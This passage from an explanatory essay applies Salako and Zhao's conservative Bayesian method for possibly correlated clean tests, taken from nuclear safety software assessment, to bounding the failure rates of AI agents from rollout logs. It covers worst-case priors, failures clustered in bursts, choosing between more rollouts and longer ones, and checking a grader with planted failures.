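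Otero found a similar limit in a different task. Intervals based on the effective sample size worked well for the underlying rate, but when the autocorrelation was 0.4 or more, nominal 90% predictions of future counts were right 83% to 91% of the time. The autocorrelation was known exactly, so estimating it better wouldn't have helped.

### Admitting doubt about independence

Engineers who assess nuclear safety software face the same problem, since they usually require a test with no failures. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent without having to specify how they depend on each other. In their two-state chain, where a failure follows a failure with probability L, the chance of n tests without failure is

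(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − L)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If L equals x, this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ, and each clean test counts as evidence. If L is 1, it reduces to 1 − x, because every later test repeats the first result. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior for both x and L, but rarely has enough evidence to justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

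In Salako and Zhao's theorem, the assessor states a distribution for the failure rate and the probabilities that the tests are positively and negatively dependent. The theorem finds the lowest confidence consistent with these, after n clean tests, that the failure rate is below a required bound. The worst prior puts all the probability of positive dependence on systems that miss the bound and sets L to 1 for them, which makes them very likely to pass every test. It puts the probability of negative dependence on systems that meet the bound and sets L to 0 for them, which makes their clean records slightly less likely.

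Salako and Zhao's example uses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which comes from a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain. If outcomes are independent, a classical test would need about 46,000 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors who, before testing, are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that it does. Each assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence.

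The lowest confidence at first rises with each clean test, almost as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. For the 63% assessor, the formula gives about 83% after 20,000 clean tests, 65% after 100,000 and 17% after a million. An assessor with the same prior who assumed independence would be 95% confident after 20,000 tests and more than 99.99% after 100,000. Doubt about negative dependence makes no visible difference.

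Confidence falls because even a good system is unlikely to produce a very long clean record if the tests are independent. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would pass a million independent tests without failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. If every test simply repeated the first result, the same system would produce a clean record almost every time. As the clean record grows, copying therefore eventually becomes the more likely explanation, even if it initially seemed improbable.

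Independent rollouts protect evaluators of AI agents from much of this. Suppose evaluators think an agent's per-step failure rate is either 0.01%, with 80% probability, or 1%, with 20% probability. Of that 20%, they assign 5 percentage points to the possibility that each rollout fails at every step or at none. After 60 clean rollouts of 50 steps, they should be 96% confident in the lower rate, and after 600 they should be 99.7% confident. But if those 5 points instead cover the possibility that the rollouts also copy each other, so that every step in the whole record fails or none does, their confidence should be 92% after 60 clean rollouts and only 45% after 600.

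### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection is that nobody believes in the worst prior. It assumes that any positive dependence is perfect and occurs only in systems that miss the target. It also changes with the number of tests, so it can't describe what an assessor believed before testing. Its results can be extreme too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider 100,000 tests without a failure, on a system that might be very reliable but can't be perfect. Under independence, the 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0047%. Assigning a probability of 0.35% to positive dependence raises the bound to 10%.

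They reply that the assessor's stated evidence doesn't rule these beliefs out, and that ordinary mistakes can have the same effect as perfect dependence. The test cases may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the grader may miss failures. In each case, the record shows no failures however many tests the engineers run. All three mistakes are plausible in AI evaluations, especially when a language model does the grading.

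The reply is convincing about mistakes that affect the whole evaluation, but less convincing about dependence between steps. If evaluators can show that at most nine in ten failures are immediately followed by another, they would need about ten times as many clean steps as they would if steps were independent, but more testing would keep increasing their confidence. The worst-case figure is therefore most useful as a check on how much a conclusion relies on independence. Salako and Zhao themselves recommend judging case by case, and find that assuming independence sometimes makes little difference.

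Salako and Zhao's results also change if the system might have no faults at all. An assessor who is 70% confident of this before testing, and gives a 5% probability to positive dependence, never loses confidence as clean tests accumulate. Their confidence rises towards 93% but can't go higher without other evidence. This is unlikely to help with AI agents. Because self-driving software relies on machine learning, Salako and Zhao don't expect it to be fault-free, and the same surely applies to language models. A clean log can't establish that an agent is fault-free either, since one that fails independently once in a million steps would pass a 3,000-step evaluation 99.7% of the time.

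### Evidence that would tighten the bound

Adding rollouts tightens the bound under every pattern of dependence, but making each rollout longer may not. Suppose the evaluators run 15,000 steps in total instead of 3,000 and still see no failures.

| Pattern within a rollout | 60 rollouts of 250 steps | 300 rollouts of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Two-state chain, half of failures followed by another | 0.04% | 0.04% |
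| Every step fails or none does | 4.9% | 1.0% |

The additional rollouts should use new tasks where possible.

Evidence about the size of bursts can help even more. If failing rollouts of an earlier version averaged five failed steps out of 50, and the new version fails in the same way, the 4.9% bound per rollout becomes 0.49% per step. Evaluators should use a cautious estimate of the average, especially if they have data from only a few failing rollouts.

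Inserting failures into rollouts would show how many more follow, but it could underestimate natural bursts, because natural failures occur more often in rollouts that were already going badly. Tests made harder than normal use will produce more natural failures. Their failure rate doesn't apply to normal use, but the length of their bursts might.

Salako and Zhao show that a few failures among many successes rule out perfect dependence, since perfectly dependent tests would all have had the same outcome. Further successes can then raise the worst-case confidence towards certainty, provided the assessor's initial doubts weren't too large. But each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

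For agent rollouts, one failing rollout out of 60 raises the upper bound on the per-rollout failure rate to 7.7%, from 4.9% with no failures. If that rollout had two failed steps, and failing rollouts average two, the per-step bound is 0.31%, well above the 0.20% at the top of the clustered interval. One failing rollout is a very small sample for estimating burst length, but a log with no failures has no bursts to measure.

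Evaluators can test the grader by planting known failures in copies of real rollouts. If the grader catches only 80% of failing rollouts, 60 rollouts with no reported failures give an upper bound of 6.1% on the per-rollout failure rate, instead of 4.9%. The planted failures need to resemble ones the agent would plausibly make, since a grader that catches obvious failures may still miss subtle ones.
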